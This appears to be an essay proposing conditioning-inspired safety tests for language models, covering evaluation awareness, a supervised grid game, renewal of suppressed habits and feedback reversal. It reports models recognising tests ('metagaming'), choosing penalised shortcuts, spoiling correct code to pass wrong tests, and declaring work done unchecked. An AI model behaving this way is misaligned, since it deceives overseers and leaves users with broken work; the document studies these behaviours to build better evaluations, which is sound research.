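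If this problem belongs to any level, it is the second, classical conditioning. But that level gives no reason to expect one bad passage in 20 to matter so much. The results of a coding version of the test also don't fit the plain expectation well. When 95% of the code in the prompt contained errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 100 to 38, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, fell only from 97 to 76. Knowledge of the subject probably helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B ignore the bad context.

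### Telling a test from real use

Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, already had separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training.

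To establish that a model acts on an awareness of being tested, and doesn't just show signs of it, an experimenter has to give the model the same task with and without the cues that suggest a test, and compare its behavior. Psychologists would call a reliable difference in behavior a discrimination.

The behaviour's level depends on the details. Burdyn and Thomas's monkeys used one shape to decide how to respond to other objects, which is a conditional rule at level 7. But a rat that presses a lever only when a light is on needs little more than level 3. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of test may require a class concept, at level 6. Because the behaviour could belong at any of these three levels, the ladder could hardly have predicted when it would appear. The plain expectation that models will notice more cues as they improve is simpler, and it fits the reported increase in awareness.

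In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid games, the visible reward penalises a dangerous shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden score always penalises it. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. The models showed no sign of behaving better under supervision, but they may not have recognised the supervisor, because the prompt did not explain the symbols in the grid.

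A better test would first establish that the model understands the cue. The experimenter could label some sessions in a log "mip" and others "dax", and explain that an inspector reviews only the "mip" sessions. The model would get identical tasks under both labels, with the meanings swapped in half of the prompts. If it ran its checks more often under whichever label meant an inspection, it would be responding to the inspection rather than to the word. Repeating the test with meaningless labels would measure chance differences.

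### Safety tests from the study of conditioning

These tests are worth running even if the ladder is wrong, because each measures one behaviour and does not depend on the order of the levels.

An extinguished response can return in the setting where it was learned, an effect called renewal, and this happened in small softmax transformers. In a language model, the suppressed behaviour could be declaring work finished without checking it. To test for renewal, an experimenter could give the model a log in which an agent does this in project A and a user corrects it in project B until it checks its work. The experimenter would then test the model in projects A and B and in a new project, C. If the old behaviour came back more in A than in C, the original setting would have revived it. Testing only in project B would then make the correction look more durable than it was.

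No known study has run a test like this on a large pretrained model. Geng and colleagues studied a closely related subject, but they measured beliefs only immediately after the debate or reading, so their results don't show how long the changes last or whether later conversation can undo them. To run this test, they would only need to add a counterargument in a different setting and then a return to the first setting.

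**Reversal after a correction.** *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly tested this by giving models 184 programming tasks in which two of the example tests had swapped answers. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, which could be right or wrong. All six models became less accurate as they revised. GPT-5 often spoiled a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed it back when a correct test appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often added further mistakes. GPT-5 made 879 such errors on 30 problems, while Claude made 698 on 57.

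Chen and colleagues call these errors reward hacking. The name is doubtful because programmers normally have good reason to trust test results. But the experiment does show that quick reversal is not always desirable, since GPT-5 accepted bad corrections as well as good ones. Evaluators therefore need to include both kinds of correction and measure how well a model tells them apart.

Training can reduce such errors. Reinforcement learning raised their number in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, but adding examples with wrong feedback to the training lowered it to 85. With these examples, accuracy on the tasks with wrong tests rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over repeated revisions, instead of falling from 47.0% to 41.4%. The model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, possibly because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback.

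In these tasks the feedback changed but the instructions did not. To test corrected instructions, an experimenter could tell an agent to save every file in one folder and, after many files, tell it to use another. The number of files the agent then saved in the old folder would measure perseveration after an explicit correction. Repeating the change would also show whether the agent got faster at switching.

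**Lasting avoidance of a failed action.** An animal that has learned from a failed action should take that action less often than if it had never tried it. Kwon and colleagues measured something similar in Qwen-3.5-9B by putting ten earlier attempts at a coding problem in the prompt and counting how often the model repeated the worst or the best one.

| What the prompt shows | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
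|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The problem and ten attempts | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The problem, ten attempts and their rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The rewards had some effect in the right direction, but the worst attempt was still more than three times as likely when the model had seen it with its low reward as when the model had never seen it. Models' low scores for suppressing habits on IMPLICITMEMBENCH are weaker evidence of the same problem. Agents that store their past attempts could therefore become more likely to repeat the bad ones.

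Neither experiment tested how long avoidance lasts when it occurs. An experimenter could show the model an action failing, add between 100 and 10,000 tokens of unrelated work, and then let it choose between that action and an equally plausible one. One control would mention the action without anyone trying it, to measure the effect of repetition alone. Another would state that someone had fixed the cause of the failure. A model that learned from the failure should avoid the action in the main test but be willing to use it again after the repair.
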